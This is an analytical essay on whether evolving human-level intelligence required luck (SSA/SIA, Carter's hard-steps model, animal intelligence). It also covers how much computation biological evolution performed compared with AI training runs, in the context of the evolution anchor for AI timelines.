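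SSA also has strange consequences. Shulman and Bostrom imagine God tossing a fair coin and creating ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Under SSA, someone who learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms should assign a probability of 100/101 to heads. The Doomsday Argument is the same reasoning applied to everyone who will ever live, with the result that our early place in the sequence makes a long human future unlikely. Several philosophers turned to SIA to escape this conclusion. In the coin example, SIA makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns her room number, which exactly cancels the later shift towards heads.

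Betting gives another reason to accept SIA. If everyone in the rooms bets on tails at even odds before seeing a number, the group wins a thousand bets when the coin lands tails and loses only ten when it lands heads. This shows which policy earns the group the most, but it's less clear whether it shows what each person should believe.

SIA is troubling because it can overwhelm almost any evidence. Suppose biologists found evidence making the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000 a trillion trillion times as probable as the hypothesis that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it evolves easily. SIA also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided we give that possibility any positive initial probability. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of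 the paper blames this on careless use of infinity rather than on SIA. That may resolve the infinite case, but the bet involves only finite numbers.

Even SIA doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We evolved after Earth had existed for 4.5 billion years and we see no sign of aliens, and few observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom think SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, which is still far more often than on one planet in 10^1000. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore grant most of what the evolutionary argument needs before looking at any biology, while everyone else needs evidence from Earth's history.

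### Carter's timing argument

The brightening Sun will probably evaporate Earth's oceans in a little over a billion years, so we evolved roughly four-fifths of the way through the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that our late arrival suggests that intelligence is rare.

Brandon Carter compared the time that intelligence typically takes to evolve with the time that a planet stays habitable. The first depends on biology and the second on the life of a star, so we have no reason to expect them to be close. Evolution typically needs either much less time than a planet has or much more. If it needed much less, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's history, and ours didn't. The remaining possibility is that it typically needs much more, and we live on one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time. This shouldn't surprise us, since observers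 can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved.

The first half of this argument is convincing. If intelligence had arisen in the first 1% of Earth's habitable period, that would have been strong evidence that it evolves very easily, so its late arrival must be some evidence against that. The second half depends on our initial assumptions. Suppose we divide the range from a million years to 10^20 years into fourteen bands, each spanning a factor of ten, and give them equal credence. Our late arrival eliminates the three bands below a billion years. Of the remaining eleven, only the band from one to ten billion years is close to Earth's habitable period, so we'd be 91% confident that evolution was lucky. If our initial range had ended at 10^12 years, the same argument would give only 67%, and nobody has a good way to choose where the range should end.

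### The hard-steps model

Carter then divided the long wait into steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change so improbable that its expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. Easy steps happen in roughly the time expected, so the odds of success depend only on the hard ones.

In this model, each hard step has a constant small chance of happening per year once the step before it is complete. If a step has an average waiting time W, much longer than the time t that has passed, the chance that it has happened is about t/W. Now take two steps, with waiting times W₁ and W₂. If their order didn't matter, the chance that both had happened would be (t/W₁) × (t/W₂). But the second step counts only if it comes after the first, and two events scattered at random over the same period fall in the right order half the time. The chance is therefore t²/(2W₁W₂). For n steps, only one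 of the n! possible orders is right, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This gives

P(t) ≈ t^n / (n! × W₁ × W₂ × … × Wₙ)

The chance P(t) of completing n hard steps by time t is thus proportional to t^n. Observers exist only on planets that completed all the steps before their habitable period T ended. The share of these planets that had finished by an earlier time t is P(t)/P(T). The waiting times cancel, leaving (t/T)^n.

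The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, used this kind of reasoning to test how many hard steps there could have been. In one of his cases there are seven, and 1.1 billion years remain of a habitable period of 5.5 billion. The share of successful planets on which intelligence appears as early as it did on Earth is then (4.4/5.5)^7, or about 21%. The same formula gives the share for other numbers of steps:

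| Hard steps | Share of successful planets finishing at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Shulman concludes from this that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps. Seven is only a rough limit, since seven steps would give a probability of 21%, which isn't unusually low, and ten would still give 11%. The limit also depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. Some models give 1.9 billion more years, which would lower the figure for seven steps to 8%. But all of these estimates rule out a hundred steps.

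Because the waiting times cancel, the model limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. Hanson illustrates this with a person who must pick five locks by trial and error within an hour. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we look only at the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, the two easy locks open quickly and the other three all take about the same time. If we replaced one of those three with a lock that takes a million years on average, it would still take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts. In the same way, life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that life begins easily. If several hard steps had to fit into the available time, the first had to come early on any planet that ended up with observers.

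The model therefore rules out only some kinds of luck. Evolution can't have depended on hundreds or thousands of improbable steps that each sped it up a little. Between the few hard steps, ordinary evolution must have been good enough to produce the progress in the fossil record. But a single hard step could be so improbable that human-level intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, and the timing of our arrival would still look normal.

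The model also limits how much luck there was in our recent past. Suppose there were seven hard steps and human intelligence was the last. The other six would be scattered over the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one hard step in that period.

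It's unclear whether the evolution of human intelligence involved even one hard step, meaning a step so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than the time available. Erdil argues in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that apes became humans too quickly for the change to have been a hard step. An interval that short would be normal only if there had been around a hundred hard steps, which the rest of the timeline makes very unlikely. I think his conclusion follows only if the step had to start from an ape's brain.

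If human intelligence could have evolved just as well from a monkey's or a crow's brain, it took much longer than six million years to appear after a suitable starting point existed.

Two complications weaken these limits. The first is that an early dead end could block later progress. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that few of the early designs can be extended to human level. Whichever design evolves first would fill the available niches and keep out better ones. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, while the lucky ones would have a normal timeline. Timing can't reveal this kind of luck, because it lies in which design evolves first rather than in how long evolution takes.

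The second complication is that catastrophes can undo a step by wiping out the organisms that carry it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added catastrophes to Carter's model. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps cluster towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that the growth in complexity over the past 500 million years could include hard steps that researchers have overlooked. That possibility weakens the evolutionary argument, because most brain evolution took place in that period.

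### Improbable steps or a slow planet

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the most pessimistic estimate. It concludes that the expected waiting times for the four transitions it considers probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Earlier analyses had used the timing of only two, the origin of life and the arrival of intelligence, according to *A Lonely Universe*, a critical review of the paper in Inference. The paper added the origin of eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including all animals and plants) and the evolution of sexual reproduction.

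The "many orders of magnitude" can't come from the timing alone. Once a step is hard, making it a million times harder barely changes when it happens on successful planets. The data can show that a step probably wasn't easy, but estimates of how far its waiting time exceeds Earth's lifetime depend mostly on the range the analyst started with. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion would change under exceptionally conservative starting assumptions, or if someone found further instances of the transitions or explained the long delays without rare chance events.

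In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of this last kind. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. They concede that the spacing of these steps fits Carter's model rather well. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. But they think the environment could have set this pace, with each step happening only once Earth could support it.

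Oxygen provides their best evidence. Judging by the highest settlements, people can't live permanently where oxygen is below about 53–59% of today's level. The atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until 420–400 million years ago, about 91% of the way through Earth's history so far. On this view, humans came late because they couldn't have survived earlier, so Carter was wrong to find it hard to imagine what could have delayed us.

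If the oxygen explanation is right, we should count the time for the later steps from about 400 million years ago. Evolution used only about 27% of the 1.5 billion years between then and the end of habitability. If there was one hard step in that period, 27% of successful planets would finish this early, compared with only 2% if there were three. The oxygen explanation therefore makes it unlikely that the later evolution of brains required a series of lucky steps, as a supporter of program evolution would hope.

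Oxygen explains the earlier steps less well. Life and photosynthesis originated before there was much oxygen, so Mills and colleagues suggest other causes for them, such as cooling seas or the growth of land. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for simple animals hundreds of millions of years before any appear in the fossil record. Carter's puzzle also remains in a new form, because it isn't obvious why an atmosphere should take about as long to fill with oxygen as a star takes to make its planet uninhabitable. Mills and colleagues accept that if oxygenation was itself unlikely in the time available, a version of the hard-steps model with geological steps would still hold. That kind of luck would hardly matter for program evolution, because programs don't need oxygen.

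They also question the usual reason for calling the steps improbable, that each seems to have happened only once. The first lineage to make a step may have taken over the available niches and kept out later attempts. Or the step may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. Their example is the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora*, whose ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium 90–140 million years ago. Some biologists regard the result as a second origin of the structures that plants use for photosynthesis. Only three species of this kind are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the same thing had happened a billion years earlier and the lineage had died out, we would probably never have known.

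Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they propose testing it by observing the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if there were no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis was a hard step.

Stevenson and Barrs, in *Re-evaluating the probability of the emergence of intelligence using suitable terrestrial data*, also think the time should be counted from the rise in oxygen. They treat art as the sign of abstract communication in our ancestors. Such communication arose at a rate of about 0.25 times per billion years if counted from the origin of life, or 1.81 if counted from the rise in oxygen that ended 550 million years ago. But both rates come from dividing one event by the time it took, and that event had to happen for anyone to calculate the rate. Their evidence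 about warm-bloodedness partly avoids this problem, because warm-bloodedness evolved at least 14 times among vertebrates. It is very unlikely to have been a hard step once oxygen was plentiful.

### Intelligence in other animals

Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, is better evidence than timing of how easily intelligence evolves. We would find intelligence among our own ancestors however unlikely it was to evolve, but our existence didn't require octopuses to be intelligent. Their intelligence is therefore the same kind of evidence as sonar, which evolved separately in bats and dolphins.

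Our last common ancestor with octopuses, which was also an ancestor of earthworms, lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, use tools and deceive one another to protect their food stores. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors. One review ranks them with the non-human great apes.

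These cases are strong evidence that getting from a worm's nervous system to learning, memory and tool use didn't require extraordinary luck. If it had, we wouldn't expect it to have happened several times on one planet. The cases are weaker evidence about how hard it was to evolve the common ancestor, or to get from the intelligence of animals like crows to that of humans.

All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so they would share any luck involved in producing the first neurons. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them rely on proteins called opsins and on certain regulatory genes that their common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor may have made its nervous system unusually easy to extend later. A single event on Earth could also have helped several lineages. If, for example, the asteroid impact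 66 million years ago made room for both large-brained mammals and clever birds, crows and elephants owe their intelligence to the same accident as we do.

Animal intelligence may also depend on designs that can't be scaled up. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that don't easily carry over to other tasks. The comparison is imperfect because an octopus is much more versatile than a chess program. But even though an octopus solves some of the same problems as our ancestors, its brain may not work in a way that evolution could have developed into human-level intelligence.

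No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of a hard step than it would be if humans had left rivals alone. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the niche of dominant tool user. The first species to reach human level may usually prevent others from doing so, in which case most civilisations would find themselves alone even if the last stage was easy. Mills and colleagues point to Neanderthals as a possible example, though biologists still debate whether modern humans caused their extinction. Neanderthals were also too closely related to modern humans to count as an independent case.

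Some animals may have had the intelligence to build technology but lacked the opportunity. Stevenson and Barrs doubt that any sea creature could develop an advanced civilisation, because it couldn't smelt metal underwater. Such obstacles would make civilisations rarer without making intelligence harder to evolve. They wouldn't matter to someone evolving programs, who would be satisfied with intelligence that never produced technology.

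The hardest parts could therefore still be the evolution of the first nervous systems or the last stage in reaching human-level intelligence. Shulman leaves both possibilities open, as well as a third, that no step after the first simple nervous systems was hard. The animal evidence raises the probability of the third but can't rule out the other two.

### What luck would add to the cost

Program evolution could need much more computation if the design of neurons, or the last stage before human intelligence, depended on luck. Luck in steps such as the genetic code and photosynthesis would not add to the computation needed, because program evolution can skip them.

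Dividing the computation for one run by its chance of success gives the expected total only if every attempt starts from scratch. One much longer run can take far less computation. Suppose there are two hard steps, each with a one in 10^10 chance of happening during a run of normal length. We'd need about 10^20 separate runs, because both steps have to happen in the same one. A single run 10^10 times as long would have a good chance of completing both, because the first step isn't lost during the wait for the second. By the t^n rule, doubling the length of a run multiplies its chance of success by 2^n, as long as the steps remain hard.

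Erdil uses this rule to estimate how much computation luck would add. He starts from Hanson's later work on "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand through space. On Hanson's figures, such civilisations start about a billion light years apart, which suggests roughly one for every 10^20 planets over ten billion years. To make success likely on one planet, its evolution would need to run longer by a factor of about 10^(20/n):

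| Hard steps | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times |
| 2 | 10^10 times |
| 3 | about 5 million times |
| 6 | about 2,000 times |
| 10 | 100 times |

Because the overall probability stays at one in 10^20, having more hard steps makes each one less improbable, and so makes the correction smaller.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, summarise Erdil's conclusion as an increase of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the evolution anchor from about 10^41 to as much as 10^47 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Six orders of magnitude lies between the formula's values for three and four hard steps. Hanson estimates about six steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve, so the figure is close to the pessimistic end of his range. One or two steps would add much more, so the figure isn't a true maximum.

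The figure also depends on how common civilisations are. Erdil admits that in an infinite universe they could be arbitrarily rare, and we would still exist. If only one planet in 10^1000 produced intelligence, three hard steps would multiply the computation by about 10^333 instead of five million. Hanson's estimate of the distance between civilisations keeps the correction manageable, but it relies on a model of how aliens would behave.

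On the other hand, there may be no need to correct for luck. Ahuja and Schmidt also report Erdil's argument that everything relevant to general intelligence may have evolved within the last ten million years. If hard steps are typically hundreds of millions of years apart, there was probably none in that period, and program evolution wouldn't need to repeat any lucky step. But this assumes that the programs start with something as good as an ape's brain. If they start from scratch, they also have to find a design that can be extended that far, and we can't learn from the clever animals on Earth how lucky their common ancestor was to have one.

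## How much computation biological evolution carried out

To find out whether computers could soon match the work of natural selection, we need figures for both in the same unit. The usual unit is the FLOP, or arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Evolution did no arithmetic, so every estimate starts with something scientists can count or measure, such as neurons, sunlight or DNA, and converts it into operations. Most of the uncertainty comes from this conversion.

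Even if we knew exactly how much computation biological evolution carried out, we wouldn't know exactly how much program evolution would need. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish what evolution did from what people would have to do to evolve intelligence with modern software. People could leave out some of what evolution did.

### Neurons

In an evolutionary algorithm, testing candidates usually takes far more computing power than producing them. Selecting for intelligence plausibly means simulating how each candidate's brain develops, learns and thinks, so the computing power needed depends on the number of neurons simulated. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons rather than organisms.

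The estimate starts with 10^19 living insects and assigns each one 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. This figure is deliberately generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. The result is 10^24 insect neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25. Humans add little to this total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

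To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run these 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than in life. The speed it needs is therefore 10^34 times the cost of simulating one neuron in real time, and that cost depends on the level of detail:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total for the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
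| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be about 10^34. At 10^31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get only one operation every 17 minutes of simulated life.

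Correcting the mistake strengthens their conclusion that even a century of continued growth in computing power would not close the gap. Ordinary computers had been improving by a factor of ten every 6.7 years, or about 15 orders of magnitude in a century. The fastest supercomputer of their day managed 10^16 FLOP/s, so after a century at that rate supercomputers would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s. That is just enough for the low end of their printed estimate, but a thousand times too slow for the corrected low end. On the corrected figure, a year on the fastest supercomputer of their day would have covered about 0.03 seconds of evolution, rather than half a minute.

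Cotra's evolution anchor also counts activity in nervous systems, but with fewer steps. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her derivation. Nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds (2 × 10^16 would be closer). About 10^21 nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any time, and she assumes that each performs 10^4 FLOP/s. That gives a total of 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

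She uses nematodes to stand for all animals after comparing them with humans. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, about as much as all nematodes. But there were far fewer humans for most of history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same, so she concludes that the average ancestor was more like a nematode than a human.

Cotra's result is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but this is partly a coincidence. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so her figure for nematodes works out at about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's least computationally demanding model allows one. Her figure for people works out at about 10,000 per neuron. Her calculation leaves out insects, which come between worms and people in brain size. If Shulman and Bostrom's 10^24 insect neurons each perform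 between 33 and 10,000 FLOP/s, insects alone perform between 3 and 1,000 times as much computation as her nematodes. That neuron count is generous, so the true excess may be smaller, but 10^41 could easily be too low by an order of magnitude or two.

The rate for a single human brain is also very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith used four methods to estimate it in a report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. These included modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does, and scaling up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the estimates he discusses run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Cotra's 10^15 is reasonable, but choosing another value in that range could change any total based on it by several orders of magnitude.

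### Energy

Instead of counting brains, we can ask how much computation Earth's energy supply would allow. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Resetting a memory cell to 0, when it could have held either 0 or 1, destroys one bit. The cell must then release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At about 300 K, the temperature of Earth's surface, the minimum energy is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives an upper limit on the number of bits that anything could have erased.

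In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil applies this idea to the whole planet. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps. Earth has about 4 × 10^24 joules to work with each year, roughly the sunlight it absorbs. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, this would pay for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then makes four deductions:

- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
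- 4 to 5, because real systems use much more than the minimum energy
- 2 to 3, because most of the energy contributes nothing to evolution
- 2, because Earth is at 300 K rather than 3 K

The deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36 a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, though his steps would allow anything from 10^43 to 10^46 over that period. The starting figure and the temperature correction are solid physics, while the other deductions are guesses. In reply to a critic, Erdil agrees that the Landauer bound is very loose, but says a loose upper bound is easier to justify for a process that nobody understands well.

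It's less clear what this ceiling applies to. Ahuja and Schmidt ask whether a decaying leaf or an extinction counts as processing information. They also note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process did, in which case the simulation could exceed the ceiling. If the chemistry inside cells counts, nervous systems are only part of the total. According to a Santa Fe Institute page on the thermodynamics of computation, the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than current supercomputers, counting all the sunlight that reaches Earth as its energy input.

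Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the upper bound by replacing Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human being. They reasoned that people convert energy into computation more efficiently than the average for all sunlight, since most sunlight powers no computation. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the energy consumption of the brain alone, and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using that of the whole body. They recommend the second figure in place of Cotra's 10^41.

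These results don't follow from the method described. The spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy used per FLOP. Over a billion years, Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that uses 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2 × 10^−14 joules per FLOP, which gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Using a body's 100 watts instead gives 4 × 10^46. Both are millions of times larger than the published figures. Even if the brain performed only 10^12 FLOP/s, the result would be 2 × 10^44.

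To reach the published figures, we'd have to assume that only about one joule in three million went into computation. This may well be realistic. If plants capture one joule in a thousand, animals get one in a hundred of those, and nervous systems use one in thirty of what animals get, then nervous systems use one joule in three million. But these fractions are guesses about how much energy nervous systems used, so a total based on them isn't an upper bound and gives us no reason to lower the upper bound of 10^41.

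### DNA

An estimate based on DNA covers all life, not just animals. Yampolskiy quotes an estimate by Landenmark and colleagues that the world's cells contain 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the units of DNA, give or take 3.6 × 10^37. To measure processing speed, Landenmark and colleagues used transcription, in which an enzyme copies DNA into RNA at about 30 bases a second. They calculate that the biosphere would perform about 10^39 operations a second if enzymes were transcribing all DNA at this rate.

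That multiplication treats every base pair as having its own enzyme, although a single enzyme covers dozens of base pairs. With one enzyme per thousand base pairs, the rate would be a thousand times lower. Landenmark and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the world's DNA is in use at any moment. They claim more cautiously that the rate exceeds 10^24 operations a second.

Mahoney, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, counts the DNA copied when cells divide. He assumes 10^31 cells with 10^6 base pairs each, dividing every 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Life then copies 10^31 base pairs a second, or 10^48 over three billion years. Including transcription and protein synthesis raises his total to about 10^50. Landenmark and colleagues' maximum rate, kept up for the same period, would give 10^56.

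Mahoney suggests that computers might become this powerful by about 2080, if their power grows tenfold every five years. He puts the world's present computing power at 10^20 operations a second. Evolution's 10^50 operations, spread over three billion years, come to 10^33 a second. That is 13 orders of magnitude more, which would take 65 years of growth to reach. The world's computers would then match the speed of evolution in about 2080, but repeating all its operations at that speed would take another three billion years.

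Copying operations and FLOP measure different things, so one can't be converted into the other at a fixed rate. Copying a base involves only two bits, and a computer can copy dozens of bases at once by moving a single block of memory. Finding out what the copied genome does takes far more computation, because it means simulating proteins, a body and perhaps a lifetime of behaviour. Mahoney's 10^48 operations mostly went into producing new bacteria, whereas the neuron estimates cover the activity that tests a nervous system. So although Mahoney's figure is ten million times Cotra's, it does not represent ten million times as much computation.

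Other estimates are far smaller. Yampolskiy quotes an estimate of 10^12 generations since life began, which is fewer than the steps a phone's processor performs in an hour. That figure covers only the generations along a single line of descent and leaves out everything else that was alive at the same time. Shulman and Bostrom cite Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Baum used it to argue that evolution can't have relied on brute force, because there are far more possible genomes than that.

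### Computation and information

All these totals measure activity, but natural selection uses very little of it. A worm's neurons are active all its life, yet selection responds only to how many offspring the worm leaves. Biologists have therefore also tried to measure how much information selection adds to a genome. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. DNA has four letters, so specifying one letter takes two bits.

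Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start with the size of the human genome, which takes about 700 megabytes to store. At least 7% of it is under purifying selection, meaning that changes there usually reduce fitness. This suggests that selection has put at least 49 megabytes of information into the genome, about as much as the text of 80 books.

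They then show why such a count is unreliable. In a standard mathematical model of evolution, a population starts with one random genome and accumulates beneficial mutations until any further single change would be harmful. If the effect of each letter depends on all the others, a genome of five million letters reaches that point after about 17 beneficial mutations. Changing any letter would then be harmful, so by the simple count, selection would have contributed ten million bits, although chance determined all but about 17 of the letters. Real genomes aren't this extreme, but the effects of their genes do depend on one another.

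Another measure is how fast selection could add information. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that spreading a genetic variant through a whole population takes the same number of deaths however strong the selection is. Motoo Kimura later pointed out that this number equals the information gained.

Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to a 1995 paper, argues that the design of a species' traits can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, where N is the average number of offspring per pair. This is because two of the N offspring must survive to replace their parents, and selection can do no more than choose which two. Four offspring allow one bit per generation and eight allow two. All of a species' traits share this limit, so Worden expects the design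 of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. In the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees, at 20 years a generation, the design of our ancestors' brains could have gained at most 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes.

Later work found that selection can accumulate information much faster. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* notes that David MacKay showed sexual reproduction speeds up this gain. Two useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete with each other unless sexual reproduction allows a descendant to inherit both.

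Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from those of pure chance. If selection fixes n particular letters and leaves the rest to chance, it has added 2n bits. Their limit is:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

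Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. It is zero if everyone has the same expected number of offspring, and one if half the population has none while the other half has twice the average.

For a population of 10,000 that reproduces sexually, with C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that adds up to at most 6 × 10^8 bits, or 10% of what a human genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have gained this much. Selection gets close to the limit only when it acts weakly on each gene, and real selection is sometimes strong or changes direction. When selection on a single gene is extremely strong, the gain per unit of C can fall from N bits to one.

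Weak selection can add a lot of information if it acts on many genes. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each with a variant that raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit per gene, but 88 bits across all 1,000.

The same limit applies to evolutionary algorithms, where N is the number of programs tested in each generation. If the worse half of each generation is discarded and the better half is copied, C = 1 and the search gains at most one bit per program tested. If human-level intelligence required 49 megabytes of information, the search would need at least 400 million tests. If each test ran a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 years, that many tests would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, several hundred million times less than the evolution anchor.

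That is only a minimum, because the amount of information in a design doesn't show how hard the design is to find. A random 256-bit password contains 32 bytes, but guessing it could take 10^77 attempts, since a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. The minimum is realistic only if small improvements in a program reliably raise its score. The total computation evolution carried out is useful because it includes the failures and detours that a count of bits leaves out.

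According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin has proposed measuring the size of the search instead, by working out how many brain designs evolution could have explored and how much computation various search methods would need to find the human one among them. This gets closer to what we want to know, but nobody can yet define the set of possible designs. Brains have complicated wiring that changes over a lifetime, and Lin thinks evolution's range of designs was much larger than that of 2020 algorithms.

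### The gap to present training runs

Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, was about 5 × 10^26, one of the largest published for any model that year. The table shows how far the estimates for evolution exceed it:

| Estimate | What it counts | Total | Orders of magnitude above 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
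|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Activity in nervous systems | 10^41 FLOP | 14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | Simulating neurons | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP | 15 to 25 |
| Erdil | Computation that Earth's energy would allow | 10^45 FLOP | 18 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, as published | Sunlight used as efficiently as by a human | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP | 14 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, recalculated | The same | 4 × 10^46 to 2 × 10^47 FLOP | 20 to 21 |
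| Mahoney | Copying of DNA | 10^48 base pairs | Not comparable |

AI companies rarely publish these figures, so more recent models may have used considerably more computation. But even a 2026 training run that used a hundred times as much as Grok 4 would still be more than 12 orders of magnitude below Cotra's total.

By Cotra's figures, the world's worms would perform as much computation as GPT-4's training in about two seconds, and as much as Grok 4's in about fifty. Ahuja and Schmidt find it hard to take the anchor seriously because GPT-4 can do far more than one would expect from two seconds of worm activity. A commenter on Erdil's post goes further, saying that any theory based on evolution's total fails to explain the success of deep learning. Erdil replies that the total is meant as an upper bound, which is a fair defence of the anchor, though the bound is very loose.

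Faster growth in computing power won't be enough to close the gap. Erdil notes that training computation grew by six or seven orders of magnitude in a decade, and at that pace another 14 would take 20 to 24 years. But a run of 10^41 FLOP would need an impossible amount of energy. Even if chips could perform 10^13 operations per joule, which is optimistic for present hardware, the run would take 10^28 joules, or all the sunlight that Earth absorbs in 2,500 years.

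Even with perfectly efficient chips operating at Landauer's limit, the run would need about 50 to 500 times as much energy as humanity uses in a year, assuming 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle get around the limit, but otherwise most of the energy savings have to come from doing fewer operations.

Applied to Cotra's total, and with the same optimistic chips, Shulman and Bostrom's possible savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude would mean very different things:

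| Saving | FLOP remaining | What the run would require |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders | 10^36 | More than 150 years of the world's energy use |
| 10 orders | 10^31 | About 30 large power stations for a year |
| 25 orders | 10^16 | About ten seconds on one fast AI chip |

Starting from the lower estimates, a saving of about ten orders of magnitude would make the run enormous but conceivable. A saving of 25 orders is not believable, because it would let anyone evolve human-level intelligence in seconds. It is more plausible starting from 4 × 10^51, but that total is so high only because it assumes a very detailed simulation of every neuron. Switching to a simpler neuron model accounts for up to ten of the 25 orders, and the lower estimates already include that saving, so subtracting all 25 from them would count it twice.

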